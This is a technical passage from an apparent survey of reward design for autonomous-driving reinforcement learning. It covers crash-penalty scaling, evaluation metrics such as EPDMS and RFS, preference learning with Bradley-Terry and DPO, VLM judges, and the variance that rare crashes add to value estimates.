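The audit is several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards in 2024 but didn't rerun the calculations. The eight checks were the only method they found for validating a reward, and they consider some of them impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving in traffic. They suggest using programs that generate dangerous scenarios to build automatic checks.

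Some recent work still uses small crash penalties. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) subtracts 50 for a collision and adds 100 for reaching the goal. With those two terms alone, attempting the drive has a higher expected reward than doing nothing if the car crashes in fewer than two out of three attempts. The full reward also has terms for safe distances, smoothness and distance to the destination, which may change this threshold.

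### From pass or fail to a score

A single wrong comparison shows that a reward has a fault but not how bad it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the preference check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (Knox is one of the authors.) A person compares pairs of options, which can be single drives or gambles between drives, and the designer works out which option in each pair has the higher expected return. If $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree, the score without ties is

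$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

It runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

For the 10 km trip, suppose a person ranks four options from best to worst: arrive safely, stay parked, take a 10% chance of crashing halfway, crash halfway for certain. With a crash penalty of 20, the returns are 100, 0, 93 and 30. This reward ranks two of the six pairs in the wrong order, so it scores 0.33. With a penalty of 1,000, the returns are 100, 0, −5 and −950. All six pairs are then in the right order, and the score is 1.

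But that reward still allows a crash every 100 km. If the gamble had carried a 5% chance of a crash, its return would have been 47.5, well above the return for parking. A high score is only as informative as the comparisons behind it, so comparisons for driving need to include risks near the level people would accept. Those risks may be too small for anyone to judge reliably.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged when all the options start from the same distribution of states. In their study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants who could see the score were 41% more successful at picking rewards that produced good policies than when they couldn't see it. The study used a simple simulated task about hunger and thirst, so it doesn't show that the score would help with a driving reward.

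### Checking EPDMS against people

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked EPDMS, the extended score from version 2 of the NAVSIM benchmark, by first scoring the human drivers whose trips make up the benchmark. The drivers were trained operators, so a score that matched expert judgement should have given them nearly full marks. They averaged 0.90 on the test scenes, with 0.87 each for lane keeping and progress.

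The lane-keeping term in EPDMS drops to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. In one example, the first path moves slightly to the left to leave a safe gap, while the second stays closer to the centre but makes needlessly little progress. The human annotator preferred the first path, but EPDMS gave the second a higher score.

This is because lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so breaking the lane-keeping rule lowers the total as much as a drop of 0.4 in the progress score. Suppose the path that makes room gets 0.95 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, the cautious path gets 0.7 for progress, and both get full marks on everything else. The path that makes room then scores 0.859 overall, and the cautious one scores 0.906.

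Song and colleagues then collected 5,730 pairs of paths from scenes where they expected EPDMS to go wrong. Each pair contains the path the human drove and an alternative from a fixed library.

- **Lane keeping against progress (3,289 pairs).** One path breaks the lane-keeping rule, and the other obeys it but scores at least 0.2 lower on progress. In some pairs the human broke the rule, and in others the alternative did.
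- **Progress alone (2,441 pairs).** The human scored 0.75 or less for progress, and the alternative scored at least 0.2 more. Both paths got full marks on everything else.

The paper's main author labelled the 1,166 test pairs and discarded any that were too ambiguous to judge. EPDMS matched the labels on 41.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Song and colleagues picked the pairs to expose EPDMS's weaknesses, so this result doesn't mean that it is wrong more than half the time in ordinary driving. In the pairs that differ only in progress, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, but the main author preferred the slower human path in 60% of them.

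The comparison also appears to leave out the official score's filter. *DriveVLA-M0* explains that this filter excuses a violation if the recorded driver got 0 on the same term. With the filter, the human drivers could not have averaged 0.87 for lane keeping. In the example above, the path that makes room would score 0.984 with the filter and beat the cautious one if the recorded driver also moved over. The filter would not help in scenes where the recorded driver stayed in the lane or where the paths differ only in progress.

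To do better than EPDMS, Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model (VLM) with 7 billion parameters as a judge. Its input is three camera images, a map with both paths drawn on it, the car's current motion, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. They first trained it on 1,100 examples of reasoning written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched the training labels. The judge's answers matched the human's on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 48.0% before training and 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training.

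Always choosing the path that the human had driven would do slightly better. It would be right 78% of the time, because the annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The judge's input doesn't identify the human's path, but the judge may have learned to recognise human-looking paths instead of assessing the scene. The training labels make this more likely, because Song and colleagues automatically marked the human path as better in every training pair that set lane keeping against progress. Swapping the order of the two paths also changed the judge's answer in 18% of the pairs.

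Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on DriveCritic, used a larger set of human judgements in *DriveJudge*. They looked for recorded human driving that scored poorly on rules like those in EPDMS and asked annotators whether it was reasonable in context. The annotators labelled only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second clips as failures, so a low score on these rules was usually a false alarm for human drivers.

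Sun and colleagues measured how well EPDMS separated reasonable driving from failures on 1,083 test clips. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gets 50%. EPDMS got 57.7%, while their own system, DriveJudge, got 78.9%. DriveJudge uses a VLM to decide which rules apply to the scene and leaves the measurements to ordinary code. For example, if the car has to move over for an obstacle, the VLM can switch off the lane-keeping rule. On 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, DriveJudge picked the preferred path 6.5 percentage points more often than DriveCritic's judge.

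Splitting the work this way makes the score easier to inspect, because a developer can see which rules the VLM applied and what each one measured. But it also lets the VLM switch off rules, including the collision and time-to-collision checks, so if the VLM misreads the scene, the score could miss the danger it is supposed to catch.

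## Learning from comparisons instead of a written reward

Developers have to revise a written reward formula each time they find a fault in it. Instead of writing a formula, they can collect judgements about which of two drives is better and train on those.

A designer who scores waiting behind the van against passing it carefully has to decide how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. A person can say which is better without working out that number. Yang and colleagues note that such comparisons are easier to obtain, and that the question in traffic is often which of several feasible paths is most appropriate. Raters also don't need a common scale, since two people who would give the same path a 7 and a 5 can still both rank it first.

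A comparison shows which path is better but not by how much. A path that hits a pedestrian and a path that brakes slightly late each count as one loss against a safe path.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to recover sizes from a set of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every trajectory $\tau$ has a hidden score $r(\tau)$, and that people pick the higher-scoring one more reliably when the gap is larger:

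$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_A)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

(This $\sigma$ is the logistic function and is unrelated to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.) Suppose 90 out of 100 people prefer waiting to a close pass. The gap in scores that fits their answers is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If only 60 prefer waiting, the gap is about 0.4. So the size of the gap depends on how often people disagree. If all 100 agree, a larger gap always fits a little better and there is no best value, so something else has to limit the scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only differences count.

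One way to use the model is to first train a reward model, a network that predicts $r$, by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big)$ over all the pairs, where $\tau^+$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau^-$ the rejected one. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, often PPO, to train the policy to get high predicted rewards. Developers of language models call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

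The second step can go wrong in a familiar way. The reward model is only reliable for trajectories like those that people compared, and reinforcement learning will find any unusual trajectory that it overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the imitation-trained one. In a scene $s$, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r(s,\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

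The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trajectories that the policy chooses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this difference more heavily.

### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation has four steps.

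1. **Find the best policy for a known reward.** Define a new policy that takes the reference policy and reweights each trajectory by its reward:
$$\pi^*(\tau \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid s)\, e^{r(s,\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid s)\, e^{r(s,\tau)/\beta}$$
With this definition, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

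2. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives
$$r(s,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$
Any reward can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is best for it. The awkward part is $Z(s)$, a sum over every possible trajectory.

3. **Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model.** The model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories start from the same scene, so $\beta \log Z(s)$ appears in each and cancels.

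4. **Fit the policy to the judgements.** Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. This means minimising
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid s)}\right)$$

In one pair from the blocked lane, waiting is preferred to the close pass, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If, after some training, the log-ratios are +2 for waiting and −3 for the close pass, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as before to wait and a twentieth as likely to make the close pass. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The factor that scales the pair's gradient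 also falls from 0.5 to 0.378, because the policy already ranks the pair correctly.

Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the policy would have become less likely to wait and the probability would have moved to other plans that nobody compared. DPO raises the probability of one trajectory relative to another but doesn't fix either probability, which is one reason driving developers usually combine it with imitation.

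DPO needs no critic or reward network, but the policy must be able to give a probability for any trajectory in a pair. These systems therefore either choose from a fixed set of paths or build a path from small movements with known probabilities. Most of the remaining design work is in creating the pairs, because a person or an automated method has to decide which trajectory is better.

### Human raters

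*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used human judgment to build its end-to-end driving dataset, which contains 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. In a test on 6.4 million miles of driving, Waymo's filters and reviewers kept about 0.03% of it.

For each recording, a rater marks the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good, and scores each from 0 to 10.

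Waymo's instructions to raters in effect define the score as a short weighted sum. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. When a path has several faults, the rater may take off more. By default, a near miss loses as many points as a late reaction, and two small faults lose as many as one dangerous one.

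The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses these three paths to grade a policy's plan. It looks at where the plan puts the car after 3 and after 5 seconds. A plan gets the rating $s$ of a path if it stays within a tolerance of it. For a car moving at 11 metres per second or faster, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, growing to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At walking pace it is half as large. Outside the tolerance, the score falls to

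$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where $d$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors, each divided by its tolerance. RFS takes the best result among the three paths, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose a fast-moving car's plan follows a path rated 10, but is 1.5 metres to one side of it at 3 seconds and back within tolerance at 5 seconds. The plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds. If neither of the other paths gives it a higher score, its RFS is the average, 6.6.

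Because of the floor, a plan that resembles none of the rated paths gets a 4, the same score as a plan that copies a path rated 2. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and a fast plan that runs between them gets a 4, as would a sensible plan in the same gap.

To check the score, Xu and colleagues made three improvements to a baseline model, such as adding cameras, that should help it in rare situations. Its RFS rose with each one, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. Across 19 entries on the public leaderboard, RFS was only weakly related to how closely plans followed the recorded drive. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the leaderboard figure is an average over eleven categories of scene. Good systems score close together, and the paper lists 7.86 and 7.84 for two of the best published methods.

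Each scene has three rated paths, which give at most three pairs to compare. A developer can also skip the pairs and use RFS as the reward, as the critic-free method DIAL does.

### Takeovers

A safety driver who takes the wheel also makes a comparison, judging that the car was about to do something worse. Companies record these takeovers, but *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a lack of public data and simulates them in CARLA instead. The safety driver's role is played by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads every road user's exact position from the simulator. It runs alongside the policy and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's.

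In each pair, the program's action is preferred and the policy's most probable action is rejected. Liu and colleagues first train the policy to imitate the takeovers, using DAgger. They then apply SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and requires a minimum gap between the two actions. They repeat both steps with new takeovers collected while the updated policy drives.

On Bench2Drive, imitating the takeovers raised the driving score from 61.8 to 63.6 and the success rate from 25% to 30%. Comparisons alone gave 63.4 and 33%, and combining the two gave 65.9 and 35%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one, while comparisons help less if the policy can't yet produce a good action. Four rounds of the combined training raised the driving score to 71.4 and the success rate to 41%. In overtaking scenarios,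 which are the closest to the blocked lane, success rose from 13% to 36%. The average distance between the policy's plans and the recorded paths also rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so an open-loop test of distance would have rated the policy slightly worse after training.

People play only a small part in making these pairs. Rules trigger every takeover and choose every preferred action, and a manual check then removes the few recordings in which PDM-Lite drove badly, for example by crashing or getting stuck. PDM-Lite also uses information that the policy doesn't have. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind the van, the pair trains the policy to brake in a scene that looks clear.

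### Rule scores

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, take their comparisons from PDMS, the NAVSIM score that multiplies safety gates by a weighted average. Their policy chooses from a menu of 8,192 four-second paths, which they made by clustering human drives. Before any comparisons, they train it towards a target that combines similarity to the human's path with PDMS:

$$p(\tau) \propto \text{Sim}(\tau)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(\tau)$$

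Training on similarity alone gave an average PDMS of 82.5 out of 100, training on PDMS alone gave 87.2, and combining them gave 88.8. The policy trained only on PDMS made the most progress but caused more collisions than the one that only imitated.

The DPO stage starts by sampling 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred path is the one that scores highest on the combined target. Shang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the rejected path. A path counts as "unsafe" if its PDMS is below 0.3.

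| Rejected path | PDMS after training |
| --- | --- |
| None (no DPO) | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 89.3 |
| Unsafe path closest to the preferred path | 89.7 |
| Unsafe path closest to the human's path | 90.0 |

The policy usually learns little from comparisons with the lowest-scoring path. A path that drives straight into the van is worse than almost any other, and the policy was already unlikely to choose it. The policy can learn more from a path that goes round the van as the human did but clips its mirror, because that path is wrong despite closely imitating the human's. According to the paper's table, the two harder kinds of pair gain 0.4 and 0.7 points over the simplest kind. The paper's text gives these gains as 0.9 and 1.2 points, but the table shows that those are the gains over using no DPO.

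The final score was 90.0, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner with perfect perception, and 94.8 for the human drivers. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the driving score was 62.0.

The method, called Safety DPO, uses PDMS as its only source of information about safety. The PDMS formula is no longer the policy's reward, but it still determines which path is preferred in each comparison. In the blocked-lane example, pulling out close in front of the oncoming car scored 0.583, well above the cut-off of 0.3, so DriveDPO would never use this path as the rejected one.

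The close pass could become the preferred path. Suppose the recorded driver went round the van, and the policy samples only two kinds of path, waiting (0.667) and the close pass (0.583). The close pass gets the higher combined score if, measured over the whole path, it is at least 1.3 metres nearer to the driver's path than waiting is. The difference would be much larger than that for a car that stays behind the van, so DPO would train the policy to prefer the close pass. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS can't capture every risk, and that the design of the rules and the precision of the simulator limit their preferences.

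### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can compare paths by looking at the scene, without a formula. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses one to label pairs of paths for a policy that builds a path from small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. For each scene, the policy generates 12 paths for the next five seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without extra training, receives five wide camera views taken a second apart, an overhead drawing of each path, and the car's speed and route. The researchers prompt it to describe the scene, find the important objects, predict how they will move and name the risks before it picks a path. The chosen path is labeled as the preferred one in 11 pairs, one with each of the other paths.

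The picks had an average RFS of 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the policy's most probable path. Xu and colleagues argue that RFS doesn't reflect small improvements within its tolerance, and the picks were 8% closer to the path that human raters liked best.

They then trained the policy in several ways.

| Training | RFS | Average distance from the top-rated path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
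| VLM pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and VLM pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on the VLM's comparisons alone raised RFS by 0.15 but moved the plans 0.68 metres further from the top-rated path. This would be consistent with how DPO works, since it widens the gap between two paths' probabilities without fixing either one. Imitating the top-rated path raised RFS by 0.55. The comparisons helped more after imitation, adding another 0.32.

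Surprisingly, training on pairs from a VLM gave a better RFS than training on pairs from people. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the VLM supplies 11 pairs per scene while the human ratings supply only 3, and because human ratings can be noisy. They didn't test either reason by training on equal numbers of pairs, and the two sets differ in several other ways.

The 11 pairs come from a single choice, so they all have the same winner and don't rank the other paths against each other, whereas rating three paths can give a complete order of those three. If the VLM picks the worst of the 12 paths, all 11 pairs are wrong. Such mistakes are plausible, since even DriveCritic's specially trained judge sometimes changed its answer when the two paths swapped places.

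The policy may also have had less left to learn from the human pairs, because it had already imitated the top-rated path, which those pairs use again as the winner. The VLM's choice was a new training target. The VLM also picked it from the policy's own output, so the rejected paths were ones the policy might have driven. Waymo's raters scored paths from a separate sampling process, which may have included paths the policy would hardly ever choose, and DPO gains little from lowering the probability of such paths.

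Noise alone doesn't explain the results well either. Policies trained on the human pairs were closer to the top-rated path, at 2.67 metres against 2.88, and noisy labels should hurt both measures. A fairer test would train on three of the VLM's 11 pairs, or ask people to choose from the same 12 paths. The 0.15 gap in RFS is also small for 479 validation scenes, so part of it could be chance.

Gen-Drive, a 2024 system by Huang, Weng and colleagues, used a vision-language model's judgements to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train a trajectory generator to produce trajectories that scored higher. Chen, Li and colleagues object in *DriveReward* (2026) that reward models built on preferences have difficulty capturing the explicit measures that safe driving requires.

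### Learned scorers

DriveReward is a VLM with 1 billion parameters that takes the place of the reward model in the two-step route, but it learned to predict seven separate scores instead of learning from comparisons between trajectories. The simulator supplied five of the scores, which are the parts of PDMS. A rule scored route following by checking whether the path ended near enough to where the human went. A larger VLM judged whether the path ran a red light or crossed a solid line.

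DriveReward needs only a front camera image, the car's motion, its instruction and the path, while PDMS also needs the exact positions of other road users, which most recorded driving doesn't include. But DriveReward is less accurate than PDMS. On 5,000 test samples, it was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about leaving the road 81.2% of the time. The best general VLM in the comparison was right about collisions 64.2% of the time. DriveReward's estimate of progress was off by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

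Errors of that size make it hard to tell similar plans apart. Using DriveReward to choose among another policy's four plans per scene raised PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5. Always choosing the best plan would have raised it to 93.0.

DriveReward did better as a reward for training. On NAVSIM, a policy with 8 billion parameters scored 85.6 after imitation and 86.8 after reinforcement learning on DriveReward's predicted PDMS. It scored 87.9 with the real PDMS as the reward, and 88.4 when DriveReward's scores for route-following and legality were added to the real PDMS. The real PDMS has an unfair advantage here because it is also the metric used to test the policy.

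Bench2Drive uses a different score, and DriveReward had never seen CARLA's artificial streets. The rewards came out in the same order there.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus predicted route-following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

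Using the predicted score improved the driving score about three quarters as much as using the calculated one. The predicted score is useful when developers can't calculate PDMS, but those who can would do better to use PDMS and add the two extra terms.

Comfort fell each time the driving score rose. PDMS has only a pass-or-fail check for comfort, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because nearly every path in the data passes. A term that is almost always 1 doesn't reward smoother driving. Liu and colleagues, whose policy also scored poorly on comfort, argue that it only makes sense to compare comfort between policies that drive about equally well, because avoiding a crash often takes hard braking. The last two policies in the table meet that condition, and the better one is still less comfortable.

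### Pairs that teach little

Yang and colleagues warn that comparisons may bring only modest gains if the two trajectories don't differ in a way that matters. DriveDPO addressed this by looking for trajectories that resemble the human's but are unsafe. This requires a score that can identify them.

Another answer is to stop using pairs. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that strict pairs waste most of the paths a policy generates. Their planner, EMPlan, uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each path. They keep the quarter of the paths closest to the human's, label them by a score built mostly from the parts of PDMS, and use the middling ones as a baseline. Training aims to raise the probability of desirable paths relative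 to that baseline and lower that of undesirable ones.

EMPlan's PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.6. It isn't clear how much KTO contributed, because the training also included a separate loss that taught the network to predict the reward, and the reported comparison has no run with that loss alone. The labels still come from handwritten rules, and two more handwritten thresholds separate good from bad.

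### Disagreement and taste

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared score. Suppose 60% of passengers always want the car to wait behind the van and 40% always want it to go round. The model fits a score gap of 0.4 in favour of waiting, as if every passenger slightly preferred it. No passenger in this group has that slight preference, and more data would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

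The driving studies do little to show how common this is. One person labelled all of DriveCritic's test pairs, and the VL-DPO paper (Xu et al.) blames noisy human ratings but doesn't measure the noise.

If the differences are real preferences, the car could adapt to its passenger. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) describes a policy trained in CARLA that takes four weights as an extra input, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The training program draws new weights at random for each drive, so a single policy learns to drive under any mixture, and a passenger can change the weights later without retraining it. A core reward for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions does not change with the passenger's choices. In tests, raising the weight on speed made the car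 faster on average, and raising the weight on comfort reduced jerk.

The passenger can choose only among the preferences the designers wrote down. The designers' aggressiveness reward favors hard acceleration and quick turning, so a passenger who wants an assertive car at junctions and a gentle one everywhere else has no weight to adjust for that. Yang and colleagues mention a system, Drive My Way, that instead aligns the policy with one person's driving habits and spoken or written wishes.

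Both approaches use only the preferences of the person in the car. The oncoming driver, cyclists and pedestrians also have an interest in how closely the car passes the van. A company that learned only from its passengers' preferences could build a car that pleases them but is worse for other road users. Surmann and colleagues' fixed core reward offers some protection, but somebody still has to write that part by hand.

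### What a few seconds can show

The judgments in these studies each cover only a few seconds of driving. Waymo's raters and Gemini compare five seconds, PDMS covers four, and a TakeAD takeover lasts two. In the blocked lane, going round the van took five seconds and waiting took twelve, so the first five seconds show one car past the van and the other standing still.

Waymo's raters can scroll through the whole recording to see what the other road users did next, which helps somewhat. But a recording shows only one outcome. If pulling out ends in a crash once in a hundred times, it will look fine in nearly every recording. The other drivers also can't react to the path being rated, as in any open-loop test.

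Knox and several co-authors raised a deeper objection in 2022. The Bradley-Terry model, as developers normally apply it to clips of driving, assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and his co-authors argue that people judge by regret instead, meaning how much worse the driver did than the best possible driver would have done from the same starting point. If $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, and we ignore discounting and chance, the regret of a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

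$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

In one five-second clip, the car waits behind the van because traffic is coming. In another, it crawls along an empty road at half speed for no reason. Under the invented reward of −1 per second, both clips return −5, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will split evenly between them. But the best driver would also have waited behind the van, so the first clip has a regret of 0. In the second clip, the car loses 2.5 seconds that it can't make up, so the regret is 2.5. With negative regret as the score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 92% of people will prefer the first clip.

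The objection is weaker when both paths start from the same scene, as in DriveDPO and VL-DPO, because $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and cancels. The comparison then depends on the reward during the clip plus $V^*(s_T)$, the value of the car's position at the end of the clip. A person who rejects a plan that stops halfway past the van, facing an oncoming car, is judging what will happen after the clip ends. DPO can use that judgement directly, since it only has to choose between plans for the same scene. A reward model that attributes the whole judgement to those five seconds will give them too low a score. If a developer then adds up such scores over a long drive, the same bad position is counted twice, once when the car gets into it and again when the consequences arrive.

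## Estimating value

A car that is halfway past the van with another car approaching is in a bad position, even if it hasn't lost any reward yet. The critic learns to predict how bad such a position is from the rewards that followed similar ones, but in traffic those rewards are often poor evidence.

### Rare disasters

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much noise rare crashes add to the return. Suppose a trip ends in a crash with probability $p$ and then returns $-C$, where $C$ is the collision penalty. Every other trip returns something between −1 and 1. The variance of the return $R$ is

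$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

Crashes alone contribute $pC^2$ to the first term. The average return can't be further from zero than $pC + (1-p)$, which limits the second term. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \ge pC^2 - (pC + 1 - p)^2 \approx pC^2$$

The approximation holds when crashes are rare and $C$ is at least $1/p$. A smaller penalty could reward reckless driving, as the break-even calculation showed.

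Take the 10 km trip again, with a reward of 100 for arriving. A standard of one crash per million kilometres required a penalty of 10 million. A policy that just meets this standard crashes on one trip in 100,000, so $p = 10^{-5}$. The standard deviation of the return is then

$$\sqrt{pC^2} = \sqrt{10^{-5}} \times 10^7 \approx 31{,}600$$

The standard deviation of the return from one trip is about 31,600, which is 316 times the reward for a safe trip. To estimate the average return with a standard error of 10, a developer would need about (31,600/10)², or 10 million, trips. Over those trips, the car would drive 100 million kilometres and crash about 100 times.

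With a penalty of 1,000, which allowed a crash every 100 km, estimating the value of a policy at that limit to the same precision would take only about 1,000 trips. The number of trips grows in proportion to the required distance between crashes, so a penalty large enough to reflect the right attitude to risk also makes value hard to learn.

During training, the critic can look accurate for a long time and then fail suddenly. In batches of 1,000 trips, 99% contain no crash, and their average return is 100. A batch with one crash averages about −9,900. The true average is close to 0. Critics usually minimise squared error, so one error of 10 million counts as much as a trillion errors of 10, and a single crash can outweigh all the other trips in its batch.

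Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the critic's prediction, only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which has to come from the same noisy returns. Some critic-free methods instead use the average return over a group of sampled drives, which has the same weakness.

These figures describe averages over whole trips. A critic can do better if the car's observation shows the danger coming. A crash that happens on one trip in 100,000 may happen one time in ten when the car is alongside the van and an oncoming car is two seconds away. A few hundred examples of that situation would give a fair estimate of its value. But ordinary driving rarely produces it, and the car needs about 100,000 trips to record one crash.

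In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) make a related argument about the policy gradient. They divide the training data into ordinary and critical situations and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but each one still adds noise to the estimate. Suppose critical situations make up a share $\rho$ of the data, and individual contributions are about the same size in both groups. The usual estimate of the gradient then has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that sets the ordinary contributions to zero. If one situation in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

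The assumption about size is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are close to random. It doesn't fit a collision penalty of 10 million, because crashes would then cause most of the noise, and ignoring ordinary driving would remove little of it. Ignoring ordinary driving also doesn't reduce how much the car has to drive, since it must still go through a million situations to find a critical one.

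Liu and Feng argue that the critical data should include both crashes and near misses in which the car avoided a collision, because the policy needs examples of success as well as failure. They would also leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger appeared.

### Sudden drops before a crash

Value can fall steeply just before a collision, and critics have trouble reproducing the drop. *ReBound* (2026) presents a method for training fast, agile driving in which the car recovers after a collision and continues. It compares two ways of training the critic on the same data. If the return stops at the collision, it falls to almost zero just before impact, and the critic trained on it gave a flatter curve that missed the drop. If the return also counts rewards after the car recovers, it falls by only about a third, and the critic followed it more closely.

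The gentler target is easier to learn because it treats a crash as an interruption. That makes sense for a vehicle that can back away from a wall and continue, but the target would give the wrong value for a crash that injures somebody.

Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had the same difficulty with a later version of LeTS-Drive, the system for driving through crowds. The penalty for a collision at the vehicle's top speed of 6 metres per second is 36,500, while the penalty for driving slowly is at most 4 per step. They found that they couldn't use this reward directly with a policy gradient method, so they replaced the collision penalty with a smooth one, $1/(9t_c^2)$, where $t_c$ is the time to collision in seconds.

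That reward is easier to learn from but weighs risk differently. Driving at full speed earns 0.05 per step, which outweighs the new penalty whenever the time to collision is above about 1.5 seconds. Even so, plain reinforcement learning produced a very conservative policy in Cai and Hsu's tests. They explain that the policy received so many collision penalties that it hardly learned what it could gain by speeding up.

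*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) keeps its reward bounded, including the penalty for a catastrophic event, because its mathematical guarantee depends on stable value estimates. But any fixed penalty is bounded, even one of 10 million, so the guarantee doesn't show how large the penalty can be in practice before the critic's estimates become unstable.

### Long horizons

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some have to cross to the other side before the road divides. The car starts preparing 300 metres before the merge area, which is 100 metres long. At 16 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the manoeuvre takes 250 decisions. An early lane change brings a benefit only if the merge succeeds, up to 25 seconds later.

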